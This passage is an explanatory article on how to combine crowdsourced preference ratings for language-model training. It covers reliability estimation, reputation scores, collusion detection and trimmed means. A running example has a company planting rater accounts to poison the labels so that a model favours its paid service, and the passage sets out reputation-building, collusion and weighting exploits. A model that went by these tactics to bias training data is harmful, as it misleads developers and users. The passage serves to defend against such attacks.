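Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters at a time, which is awkward for a large pool. If three of the 200 raters judge each of the 100,000 comparisons, any two raters have only about 15 comparisons in common. Measuring each rater's agreement with everyone who judged the same comparisons is more reliable, because it uses about 3,000 pairs of judgements per rater. But kappa still gives agreement with a careless rater the same weight as agreement with a careful one.

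### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979, the statisticians Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together. It assumes that each comparison has a true label and that each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true label. Neither the true labels nor the tables are known, but each would be easy to estimate from the other, so the method starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the two, a procedure called expectation-maximisation.

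Here is one round with three raters and ten comparisons. To keep the arithmetic short, each rater has a single accuracy instead of a full confusion matrix. We call the majority's answer "A" and assume that, before seeing the votes, both answers are equally likely to be right.

| Number of comparisons | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Probability that A is right after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
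| 3 | A | A | A | 98% |
| 3 | A | B | A | 90% |
| 3 | A | A | B | 90% |
| 1 | B | A | A | 38% |

The starting guess is that the majority is always right. The maximisation step uses this guess to estimate each rater's accuracy, which is nine comparisons out of ten for rater 1 and seven out of ten each for raters 2 and 3.

The expectation step uses these accuracies to re-estimate which response is better in each comparison. In the last row, A can be right only if rater 1 made a mistake and the others didn't, which gives 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. B can be right only if rater 1 is correct and the others are mistaken, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. The probability of A is therefore 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.081), or 38%, so B is more likely even though only rater 1, the most reliable rater, chose it.

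In the next round, the estimated accuracy of raters 2 and 3 falls to 63%, and the probability of A in the last row falls to 25%. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing. They may settle on a poor solution if the starting guess was bad.

The full method can also use votes from a rater who reverses her labels. If she is right only 10% of the time, her vote for A counts as strong evidence for B.

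MACE (multi-annotator competence estimation), which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses a simpler picture of raters. On each comparison, a rater either reports the true label or "spams", choosing a label from her own habitual mix without regard to the content. If rater $j$ reports the truth with probability $\theta_j$ and chooses label $k$ with probability $\xi_{jk}$ when spamming, then

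$$P(\text{label } k \mid \text{truth } t) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[k=t] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jk}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[k=t]$ is 1 when the label is correct and 0 otherwise. A rater who reports the truth 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin is right on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of comparisons. A rater who instead clicks the left-hand answer the other 40% of the time has the same $\theta_j$ but a different habit, and MACE can learn both. With three possible labels, MACE estimates three numbers per rater, compared with six for a full confusion matrix, so it needs less data.

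MACE doesn't model deliberate lying. The lowest score it can give a rater who reverses every label is $\theta_j = 0$, at which point her votes stop counting. It can't flip her votes back, as Dawid and Skene's method can.

Both methods also assign each rater a single reliability for all topics. A member of the storage company's team can earn a high accuracy on the 99% of her comparisons that don't involve backups, which gives her labels more weight when she lies about backups. If she has an accuracy of 90% and shares a panel with two honest raters at 70%, her label prevails over theirs for the same reason that rater 1's did. Estimating reliability separately for each topic would help, but the estimates for backups would be rough because each rater makes only about 15 backup comparisons.

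### When raters make the same mistakes

In the expectation step, the method multiplied the raters' probabilities. This is only valid if their errors are independent, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose two raters with 80% accuracy choose A and one with 90% accuracy chooses B. If their errors are independent, the probability that A is right is 64%. If the second rater copied the first, A has only one independent vote, and the probability is 31%.

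Colluding raters can exploit this. Suppose two of the storage company's accounts and one honest rater judge ten comparisons about backups. The company's accounts tell the truth on six and lie together on four:

| Number of comparisons | Honest rater | Company account 1 | Company account 2 | Method's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | B | B | B |

The method starts from the majority's choices, so it estimates the two liars' accuracy at 100% and the honest rater's at 60%. The expectation step then assigns a probability of 100% to each of the company's false labels, and further rounds change nothing. A majority vote would have got the same four comparisons wrong, but it wouldn't have marked the honest rater as unreliable.

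Assigning raters to comparisons at random is the best protection. If the company controlled six of 200 accounts and each comparison went to three raters, it would hold a majority on only about two of the 1,000 comparisons about backups. Raters can also make the same errors without colluding, for instance if several paste the comparisons into the same chatbot and submit its choice.

An owner can look for pairs of raters who agree more often than their accuracies predict. Two independent raters with 80% accuracy should agree 68% of the time, and the chance that they agree on all 15 shared comparisons is about 0.3%. But 200 raters form 19,900 pairs, so about 60 honest pairs would agree on all 15 by luck. The owner would have to give each suspicious pair about 30 more shared comparisons to rule out chance. This check would probably miss colluders who coordinate only on comparisons about backups,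 because two of them are unlikely to share even one.

### Using reliability estimates in training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of Dawid and Skene's method to preference data with three labels (A, B and tie). It computes each rater's reliability score by averaging the three entries for correct labels in their confusion matrix. A rater who guesses at random would score 0.33.

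In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the average score was 0.646, and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very little. A rater who is right 65% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting at most one of her first five labels right, so she can look worse than someone who guesses. A dataset owner who excluded the lowest-scoring raters would mostly remove newcomers. One remedy is to start everyone near the average, for example by adding 20 imaginary labels with 64.6% accuracy to each rater's record. A rater with one correct label out of five would then score 0.56 instead of 0.20.

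The scores for the other dataset, HelpSteer2, ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, but they don't describe individual people. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgements as one rater. For example, they attributed the first judgement on every comparison to "rater 0". Such scores may help with training, but the dataset's owner couldn't use them to find or exclude a dishonest rater.

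The researchers then trained models on the estimated labels, giving less weight to comparisons where reliable raters disagreed. The weighting is fairly mild. With the simplest setting, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50. They also dropped every comparison that the method judged to be a tie, which took away more of the data. In MultiPref, ties rose from 12% with ordinary vote-counting to 29%, which left 19% fewer comparisons to train on than vote-counting did. In HelpSteer2, the reduction was 23%.

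Across two models, two datasets, three training methods and three measures of quality, 32 of 36 results improved, 15 of them statistically significantly. The other four fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. With DPO on MultiPref, for example, Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that did badly on HelpSteer2 without the new method. Even with the new method, Llama-3-8B won only 26.1% on Arena-Hard after SimPO training on HelpSteer2, compared with 36.9% before any preference training.

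Most of the benefit seems to have come from estimating the labels. When the team kept the weights but went back to counting votes, the Arena-Hard result for DPO on MultiPref fell to 42.5%, slightly below plain DPO. When they kept the estimated labels but removed the weights, the result was 45.4%.

These gains came from handling ordinary disagreement better, and the datasets contained no planted attacks. The weighting could backfire against colluders, because a panel consisting only of the storage company's accounts would agree unanimously, and its false label would get the highest weight.

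## Using a rater's record to weight, suspend or exclude

A single failed check is weak evidence about a rater, because honest people fail checks too. As gold questions, repeats and expert reviews accumulate, the dataset's owner can combine the results into a reputation, a running estimate of how reliable the rater is. The owner can use this estimate to decide how much the rater's vote counts, whether to send her more work and whether to keep her labels.

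### From checks to a score

Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, give each rater two counts, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures. Both start above zero, which has the same effect as adding imaginary labels to a newcomer's record. These starting counts form a prior, the owner's guess about a rater before seeing any of her work. Each success adds 1 to $\alpha$, each failure adds 1 to $\beta$, and the score is

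$$\text{score} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

If the counts start at 3 passes and 2 failures, a new rater scores 0.60. Passing 20 checks in a row raises her score to 23/25, or 0.92. If she instead passes 90 of 100 checks, she scores 0.89, close to her raw pass rate of 0.90. The prior hardly matters after that many checks, so the examples below leave it out.

In Burke and Klein's simulations, a rater scores a success by agreeing with the label the group settles on and a failure by disagreeing. One version of their method adds the system's confidence in that label, instead of 1, to the rater's count of successes or failures. If the system is 55% sure, a rater who disagrees gets 0.55 of a failure. This gives honest raters some protection when they are in the minority on a close call.

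The owner also needs a threshold for flagging raters for review. If an honest rater passes 90% of checks on average, she has a 4.3% chance of passing 15 or fewer out of 20, so flagging raters with 15 or fewer passes would flag about eight of the 194 honest raters in the example dataset. If the owner recalculates the score after every check, more of them will eventually be flagged, because each has many chances to hit an unlucky run. A flag should therefore lead to a review, not an automatic ban.

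### How much each vote should count

Suppose raters make independent errors, both answers are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, and rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. Her vote for A is $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely if A is better than if B is better. Multiplying these ratios for all the raters and taking the logarithm gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A is better})}{P(\text{B is better})} = \sum_{\text{voted A}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - \sum_{\text{voted B}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

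Each vote should therefore have a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the rater's log-odds of being right.

| Rater's accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

One rater with 90% accuracy outvotes five who disagree with her and have 60% accuracy each, whose combined weight is 2.03. The probability that she is right is only 54%, and a sixth rater with 60% accuracy on the other side would reverse the result. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

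In *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems*, Tarable, Nordio and colleagues (2014) simulated 100 tasks and 300 raters, half of whom guessed at random. Given each rater's reliability, the system needed an average of four raters per task to reduce errors to 1%. Methods that did not use reputation needed more than 20.

The log-odds rule quickly lost accuracy when the reputations were wrong, but even rough reputations were useful for deciding who should judge each task. In a preference dataset, though, sending more work to high-scoring raters also gives an attacker with a good record more comparisons to falsify.

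Tarable and colleagues also tried a rule that infers reliability from patterns in the answers. It worked well even when reputations were inaccurate. But its error rate rose sharply when some raters were reliable on one kind of task and guessed on another, a pattern similar to a targeted attacker's uneven record. Having many raters on each task avoided this sharp rise.

### Earning trust and spending it

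The biggest weakness of a reputation is that an attacker can earn it honestly and then use it to lie. A rater who gives 90 correct answers out of 100 and then 20 false ones still has a score of 90/120, or 0.75. Her vote still outweighs the combined votes of two raters with 60% accuracy. Her weight would fall to zero only after 80 false answers in a row, including those 20.

Even this assumes that the owner checks every false label. If the owner checks one label in 20 at random, a rater who gives 20 false labels fails one check on average, and her score falls only to 0.89.

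In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017), Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman describe a similar strategy in which raters answer the first few tasks accurately and the rest at random. They cite evidence that people on real crowdsourcing sites behave in similar ways.

With one check per 20 labels, an attacker who wants to build trust over 100 checks has to submit about 2,000 labels, four times as many as each rater submits in the example dataset. The owner also gets useful labels while the attacker behaves honestly. The attack makes more sense on a long project, or on a platform where reputations carry over between projects. An attacker could also take over a shared account with a good record.

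### Giving old evidence less weight

Decay makes a reputation respond faster to recent behaviour. After each check, the owner calculates

$$\text{new score} = \gamma \times \text{old score} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{result}$$

where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the score forget old checks faster. The next table starts with a score of 0.90 and gives the typical fluctuation (one standard deviation) for an honest rater who passes 90% of checks.

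| Rule | Score after 20 failed checks | Failed checks in a row before the weight reaches zero | Typical fluctuation for an honest rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all checks, after the first 100 | 0.75 | 80 | 0.03 |
| Decay, $\gamma = 0.98$ | 0.60 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Decay, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 0.32 | 12 | 0.05 |
| Decay, $\gamma = 0.90$ | 0.11 | 6 | 0.07 |

A $\gamma$ of 0.98 looks like a good choice because the score reacts faster than the plain average without fluctuating more. With a $\gamma$ of 0.90, an honest rater's score can drop below 0.80 quite often by chance.

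Decay also makes past dishonesty count for less over time. Suppose the attacker fails 20 checks, then goes back to passing 90% of them. With a plain average, she needs about 240 more checks to return to a score of 0.85. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, she needs only about 48, and can then start lying again. The owner can prevent this by keeping a permanent record of past reviews and capping the influence of previously suspended raters at a lower level.

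### Capping weights and auditing trusted raters

A cap limits the damage from an attacker whose score hasn't fallen yet. Suppose a trusted rater with 90% accuracy judges comparisons alongside five raters with 60% accuracy. The table shows how often the group is right if she stays honest and if she starts giving the wrong answer every time.

| Voting rule | Trusted rater is honest | Trusted rater always lies |
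|---|---|---|
| Full weight of 2.20 | 90% | 0% |
| Weight capped at 1.10 | 86% | 34% |
| Equal votes, with a coin toss for ties | 77% | 51% |

The cap lowers accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points while the rater is honest. It improves overall accuracy only if she lies on more than about 12% of comparisons, but a targeted attacker may lie on just 1%. A cap therefore makes more sense on topics where the owner expects an attack than across the whole dataset.

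The owner should also keep auditing trusted raters as often as before. Cutting checks from 5% of their labels to 1% lowers the chance of checking at least one of 20 false labels from 64% to 18%.

*Internet Computing* (2016) studies how much auditing is needed in distributed computing when a "master" sends calculations to unreliable workers and uses their reputations to choose among them. The master can eventually reach a point after which its results are always correct with minimal auditing, but for some pools of honest and malicious workers it must audit every time to achieve this. The system also tracks responsiveness, the share of assignments a worker answers, which is much like counting a rater's skips.

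Audits affect raters differently depending on their motives. Christoforou, Fernández Anta and Georgiou (2013), in *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing*, distinguish workers who always answer correctly, malicious workers who always answer incorrectly, and self-interested workers who do whatever benefits them most. Their system adjusts incentives to make the self-interested workers honest and uses reputation to deal with the malicious ones. The storage company's rater fits none of these types, because she answers honestly on most topics and may not care about losing her pay as a rater if the company pays her more.

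### New accounts and mutual support

A bad reputation does little to punish a rater who can open a new account. Suppose newcomers start with a score of 0.60 and a weight of 0.41. An attacker whose score has fallen to 0.52 has a weight of 0.08, so a new account makes her vote about five times as influential.

The owner can remove this incentive by giving newcomers no weight until they pass, say, 20 checks. But with one check per 20 labels, this probation lasts 400 labels. The median rater in Zhang and colleagues' dataset supplied only 67 comparisons, so most of its raters would never finish. Checking newcomers more often shortens the probation, and the owner can add their earlier labels to the training data once they pass.

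Colluders can also raise each other's reputations if agreement with other raters counts as success. If raters choose their own tasks, three of the storage company's accounts can fill all three places on a comparison, agree on any answer and each gain a success. Random assignment makes this rare, and basing reputations on gold questions prevents it as long as the colluders haven't identified the questions.

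Burke and Klein's simulations suggest that weighted voting can fail badly when there are many attackers. With the number of attackers fixed, weighting votes by past agreement with the group raised accuracy from 71% to 78%. They then added up to 40 attackers to a pool of 40 ordinary raters and five experts. Ordinary raters averaged 60% accuracy, and attackers 15%. Weighted voting became less accurate than a plain majority vote when attackers made up about 30% of the pool.

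One likely reason is that the group's verdict determined the weights, as in the earlier example where two colluding accounts looked more reliable than an honest rater. The scheme also used raw agreement rates instead of log-odds, so a rater who agreed with the group only 15% of the time kept a small positive weight.

In Burke and Klein's tests, two of the probabilistic methods maintained their accuracy with up to about 35% adversaries, though their results varied more from run to run. Part of their advantage may come from being able to refer uncertain cases to experts, who cost five times as much as ordinary raters. The simulated adversaries also didn't target a topic or coordinate their answers.

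### Finding colluders from patterns of agreement

The earlier check for pairs of raters who agree suspiciously often can be extended to raters of different accuracy. If two raters have accuracies $p$ and $q$ and make independent errors, they agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

If two accounts each agree with the honest raters about as often as an 80%-accurate rater would, but agree with each other 95% of the time, no pair of accuracies can explain both rates.

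Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, apply this idea to the whole pool. They make a table of how often each pair of raters agrees and estimate the missing entries. If honest raters' errors are independent, their agreement rates with each other and with the attackers depend on only a few numbers per rater. The algorithm looks for raters who fit this pattern and divides the pool into two groups.

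The pattern doesn't show which group is honest, so to identify it the owner must either know one trustworthy rater or assume that most raters are honest. The method then combines the suspected attackers' labels into a single vote instead of discarding them, and counts that vote alongside the honest raters' labels.

In simulations with 60 raters and 5,000 items, the method detected attackers almost perfectly when they coordinated their lies and gave the correct answer on everything else. It was less reliable when they imitated honest raters' mistakes on the items they didn't falsify. When 30% of the raters were attackers who falsified only a small share of the items, it put everyone in one group and detected no attack. The method also gave good results on six real datasets with simulated attackers, but these attackers falsified 50% or 90% of the items.

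The storage company is a much harder case because it has only six of 200 accounts and lies on only 1% of comparisons. Two raters also have far fewer items in common, about 15 in the example dataset with three raters per comparison, compared with about 200 in the simulations. This raises the margin of error (one standard deviation) on an agreement rate of 68% from 3 percentage points to 12.

### Penalising raters for conflicts

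Jagabathula and colleagues penalize raters using the comparisons on which raters disagree. For each one, their "soft" method splits a penalty of 1 equally among the raters who chose A and another penalty of 1 equally among those who chose B. If four people choose A and one chooses B, each of the four gets 0.25 and the fifth gets 1. A rater's final penalty is her average over all such comparisons.

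Colluders can beat this method by outnumbering honest raters on chosen comparisons. *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, by the same researchers, warns that sophisticated attackers could inflate the penalties of particular honest raters this way. Its "hard" method gives the whole penalty for each side of a comparison to one rater on that side, chosen to spread penalties as evenly as possible, and then adds up each rater's penalties.

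Suppose three colluding accounts choose B on the same ten comparisons, and a different pair of honest raters chooses A on each one.

| Method | Penalty for each colluding account | Penalty for each honest rater |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 |

The soft method makes the honest raters look worse. The hard method has to divide the ten penalties for B among only three accounts and the ten for A among 20 people.

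The hard method adds up penalties, so an honest rater who labels many items may look worse than an attacker who labels few. Jagabathula and colleagues find the hard method more suitable when attackers label many items, and the soft method more suitable when they label few. In a preference dataset, ordinary disagreement also creates many conflicts unrelated to any attack.

On five real crowdsourcing datasets, removing up to 10 raters with these methods improved accuracy by an average of 9.8% across six ways of combining labels. The researchers also prove that, even if honest raters never make mistakes, $k$ sophisticated attackers can make themselves indistinguishable from $k$ honest raters, so a method that uses only the labels can do no better than guessing. In that case the owner needs some trusted answers, as in Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem.

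The researchers assume that most raters are honest, and they look for raters whose answers are unusual. For subjective questions, they define the true label as the majority opinion of the population, so an honest rater with a minority opinion is wrong by definition.

### Rewarding raters for accurate predictions

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study raters who exaggerate to gain influence. Each rater reports a probability that one answer is better. The developer trains a model using the weighted average of these reports, then learns from customers which answer they actually prefer. Each rater's weight changes according to

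$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\left(1 - a \times \text{average squared error}\right)$$

where $a$ controls how harshly the system punishes mistakes. If a rater says 0.7 and customers prefer that answer, her squared error is 0.3², or 0.09.

A rater who wants to keep as much weight as possible should report what she believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer A. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 gives 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets $a$ at about 0.12. If all her comparisons were like this one, honest reports would leave her with about three times as much weight as exaggerated ones.

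Hao and Duan prove that the system's average loss approaches that of the best single rater as the number of rounds grows. A simple average of all the reports doesn't have this property. They tested the method in simulations with randomly generated preferences, not with people.

The theory assumes that raters want weight for its own sake, but the storage company wants sales and may give up some weight to promote its service. If its rater thinks customers have a 27% chance of preferring the paid service but reports complete certainty that they will, and she does this on 1% of her comparisons, she loses only about 6% of her weight over 100 rounds. The developer also needs customers to reveal the true preference after each round, and the company could try to influence that feedback.

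### When filters remove people who disagree

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether common filters remove spammers or just people with unusual opinions. They could use only two of the 22 datasets they considered, because the rest lacked usable records of which raters were spammers.

| Dataset | Raters | Known spammers | What everyone answered |
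|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 | 19 (15%) | 350 items about harmful language, on a 3-point scale |
| Survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers | 207 | 40 (19%) | 16 questions about their experiences of the work, on a 7-point scale |

The datasets' creators had identified the spammers by combining several kinds of evidence, such as attention checks and answer patterns. These classifications could be wrong, and nobody had asked the raters to confirm them.

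The researchers ranked raters by MACE's competence score, by average Cohen's kappa and by a CrowdTruth score, which rewards agreement with other raters but penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. They then removed more and more of the lowest-scoring raters and compared the results with removing raters at random.

For each cut-off, they measured the share of raters the filter correctly classified as spammers or honest. Removing nobody gives an accuracy of 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the survey, because most raters are honest. On the survey, no filter did better than this. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did better if they removed less than 10% of raters, with the best results at 2% to 4%. That is at most five people, so even a perfect filter at this level would leave 14 of the 19 spammers in the dataset.

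Removing more people distorted the opinions that remained. On the survey, the average answers stayed close to those of the honest raters until the filters removed about 5% of people, and then the gap widened. On DICES-350, this gap grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. The filters also tended to reduce the variety of answers to each question, CrowdTruth most of all. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters this way.

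The filters failed partly because real spammers didn't answer very randomly. Most had answer patterns much like those of honest raters. The ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so their answers varied less than honest raters' did.

To test this explanation, the researchers created artificial spammers. All three filters detected spammers who answered at random, but most failed on spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE identified these perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where the same answer was the most common one for most questions, so a rater who always gave it looked highly competent.

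Agreement can favour this kind of spam. Suppose that on every question 70% of honest raters answer "no", and different raters answer "yes" each time. Two honest raters then agree 58% of the time, but a rater who always answers "no" agrees with an honest rater 70% of the time.

These results come from rating scales, so they may not carry over exactly to comparisons. Randomising the order of the answers would expose someone who always clicks on the left, but if most people usually prefer the longer answer, it wouldn't expose someone who always picks that one. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence that doesn't depend on opinions, such as time spent on each task and test questions with clear answers.

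### Protecting minority views

Filtering by agreement could make the storage company's attack stronger. Suppose 20 of the 200 raters are honest but have unusual tastes, so they choose the more popular answer 60% of the time instead of 80%. They agree with a typical rater about 56% of the time, compared with 68% for most raters and 67.5% for the company's accounts. Removing the tenth of raters with the lowest agreement would remove nearly all of these 20 and none of the company's six accounts. The company's share of accounts would rise from 3% to 3.3%.

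Reducing these raters' weights would do the same kind of harm less visibly. The owner should therefore use low agreement mainly to decide whom to check, and base weights on errors that a rater cannot defend as a matter of taste. Before removing anyone, the owner can compare the distribution of answers with and without the flagged raters. If removing them eliminates most support for one side of a contested question, they may be honest raters who share a minority opinion.

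### Suspension, appeals and quarantine

When a rater's reputation falls sharply, the owner can stop sending her work and quarantine her labels, keeping them but leaving them out of training for now. This limits the damage while someone investigates, and the owner can reverse it if the rater turns out to be honest. If she earned her good record before she began lying, the owner may only need to quarantine the labels she gave after the last audit she passed on the affected topic.

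Honest raters need a way to appeal. In the earlier six-question test, about seven of the 12 people flagged were honest, and a suspension could cost them income. The owner can tell a rater which topic raised concern without revealing the gold questions, and ask her to explain her choices in a few of the disputed comparisons. New experts should then judge a fresh set of her labels on that topic without knowing which ones caused the suspension. Testing her on other topics would mainly help a targeted attacker, who can answer those honestly.

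The owner can also use the quarantined labels to investigate, by training one model with them and one without, then comparing how often each recommends the storage service. A clear difference would show that the labels affect the recommendations, but not that the rater lied, since she might honestly prefer the service. If the owner excludes her, a restricted copy of her labels is still worth keeping. Fleisig and colleagues had trouble finding data for their study partly because earlier researchers had lost or removed the spammers' answers.

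## Combining several ratings of the same answer: median, trimmed mean and their limits

A rater's reputation falls only after the owner has caught them several times, so some false ratings get through before then. When several people rate the same answer, the owner can combine their ratings in a way that limits the damage, without knowing which ones are false. Most of these methods need numbers, such as a score from 1 to 7 for an answer or a stated margin converted to a number.

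### Four ways to combine ratings

Suppose five honest raters score an answer 5, 6, 5, 6 and 5 out of 7, for an average of 5.4. Two of the storage company's accounts score it 1.

In order, the seven ratings are 1, 1, 5, **5**, 5, 6 and 6. Their mean is 29/7, or about 4.14, and their median, the middle rating, is 5. A trimmed mean drops the same number of ratings from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 1, 5, 5, 5 and 6, with a mean of 4.4. Dropping two leaves 5, 5 and 5, with a mean of 5.

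The geometric median extends the median to raters who give several scores at once, such as one for accuracy and one for clarity. It treats each rater's scores as a point $y_i$ in space and picks the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\text{geometric median} = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - y_i \rVert$$

With only one score per rater, this is the ordinary median.

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of false inputs that can move its result arbitrarily far.

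| Rule | Result for the seven ratings | Breakdown point with seven raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.14 | 1 of 7 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped from each end | 4.4 | 2 of 7 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped from each end | 5 | 3 of 7 |
| Median or geometric median | 5 | 4 of 7 |

As the number of raters grows, the breakdown point of the mean approaches zero and that of the median approaches 50%. For a trimmed mean, it is roughly the share of ratings dropped from each end.

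A scale from 1 to 7 limits how far an attacker can move the result. One attacker among seven raters can shift the mean by at most 6/7 of a point. The dataset's owner should still reject any rating outside the scale before combining the rest, because a software error could turn a 5 into 5,000.

### How much to trim

If a panel may contain up to $k$ attackers, the owner should drop $k$ ratings from each end, which requires at least $2k+1$ ratings. The owner trims both ends because they don't know whether the attackers want a higher or a lower score. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes how trimming too little lets false ratings through, while trimming too much discards honest ones and makes the result less precise.

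The owner can set $k$ based on how many accounts the attacker is assumed to control. If the storage company controls six of 200 accounts and the owner assigns panels of seven at random, about 18% of panels contain one company account, 1.4% contain two and 0.05% contain three or more. Dropping one rating from each end is enough for the roughly 98.5% of panels that contain at most one company account.

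A rule that drops whichever ratings disagree most is riskier, because colluders can agree with each other exactly. HelpSteer3-Preference used a rule of this kind, keeping the three judgements that agreed most closely. Suppose three honest raters give 4, 5 and 6, and two company accounts both give 7. The rule keeps 6, 7 and 7, with a mean of 6.67. The plain mean of all five ratings is 5.8, which is closer to the honest average of 5.

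### Influence below the breakdown point

In the first example, the two attackers failed to move the median by giving 1. If they had given 7 instead, the sorted ratings would have been 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and the median would have risen from 5 to 6. Two raters out of seven is well below the breakdown point, but their 7s would have made the median the fourth-lowest honest rating instead of the third-lowest.

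The size of this shift is easy to calculate for a large number of ratings. Suppose the honest ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $e$ of all ratings comes from attackers who rate above everyone else. Half of all ratings lie below the median, and all of these are honest. Since honest ratings make up $1-e$ of the total, the median lies above a share $1/(2(1-e))$ of them. It has therefore moved by

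$$\text{shift} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-e)}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations from its centre. With 10% attackers, the median sits above 55.6% of the honest ratings, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. The shift is 0.32 with 20% attackers and 0.97 with 40%.

No other rule can guarantee a smaller shift, which follows from a step in a proof by Acharya and colleagues. If 10% of ratings are false, attackers can make the full set of ratings look identical in two situations whose honest averages differ by as much as 0.28 standard deviations. Any rule then gives the same result in both situations, so when the averages are 0.28 apart, it must be wrong by at least 0.14 standard deviations in one of them. Collecting more ratings doesn't help.

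Attackers can also lower one answer's score while raising another's, which doubles their effect on the gap between the two. If 20% of raters are attackers, they could reverse the order of two answers whose average honest ratings differ by less than 0.64 standard deviations.

The next table compares the rules when attackers give ratings four standard deviations above the honest average. The last column shows how many extra ratings, when nobody attacks, the owner needs under each rule to match the precision of the mean.

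| Rule | Shift with 10% attackers | Shift with 20% attackers | Extra ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.80 | None |
| Trimmed mean, 10% dropped from each end | 0.21 | 0.71 | 6% |
| Trimmed mean, 20% dropped from each end | 0.16 | 0.42 | 14% |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.32 | 57% |

These figures for the extra ratings needed to match the mean's precision assume large numbers of normally distributed ratings. With small panels the median needs slightly fewer extra ratings, but a median of seven is still only about as precise as a mean of five. If the owner expects no more than 10% attackers, dropping 20% of the ratings from each end protects nearly as well as the median and needs a quarter as many extra ratings. Dropping only 10% from each end does badly against 20% attackers because half of the false ratings remain.

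### Choices between two answers

When raters only choose between A and B, the owner can write each choice as 1 or 0. The median is then simply the majority vote. Trimming removes equal numbers of votes from both sides, so if $x$ of $n$ raters choose A, the trimmed mean is

$$\frac{x-k}{n-2k}$$

as long as each side has at least $k$ votes. If one side has fewer, the other gets everything. This number is above one half exactly when $x$ is more than half of $n$, so trimming never changes the winner. It only makes the majority look more united. If five of seven raters choose A, its share rises from 71% to 80% after dropping one vote from each end and to 100% after dropping two. This affects training only if the owner uses the share of votes instead of the winner.

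Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that the trimmed mean is the best possible rule for such yes-or-no reports in one setting. The attackers know the right answer, see everyone else's reports and collude. Honest raters are all equally accurate, but their mistakes may be linked in any way. The owner combines the reports into a number between 0 and 1, which should be as close as possible to the truth. The rule's regret is how much worse it does, in the worst case, than someone who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how they relate to the truth. The trimmed mean minimises this regret when it drops $k$ reports from each end, where $k$ is the number of attackers.

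The result holds only if the attackers' share is small enough. When both answers are equally likely to be right, the paper's formula gives a limit of 37.5% attackers if honest raters are 80% accurate, and 16.7% if they are 60% accurate. Above the limit, the owner does best to ignore the raters and always announce the same answer.

The owner also has to know $k$. Suppose there are ten raters, one of them an attacker, and the honest ones are 80% accurate. In the worst case, the average distance from the truth is 0.225 if the owner drops one report from each end, 0.257 if they drop two and 0.28 if they drop none. (Guo and Kong's own formula for a wrong guess seems to contain an error. It gives a plain average a distance of 0.08 here, which is better than the 0.20 it would have with no attacker at all.)

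A trimmed mean may be little more accurate than a majority vote. Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers to decide whether a picture belonged to a particular class, such as cats, and added attackers who always opposed the majority. A randomised version of the trimmed mean and a majority vote were both about 96% accurate.

Letting raters report probabilities instead of choices can make the worst case much worse. Suppose one honest rater knows the truth and reports 100%, while the other honest raters know nothing and report 50%. If a single attacker reports 0%, the owner can't tell which of the two confident raters is honest. Guo and Kong prove that, if such situations are possible, the safest result is always 50%.

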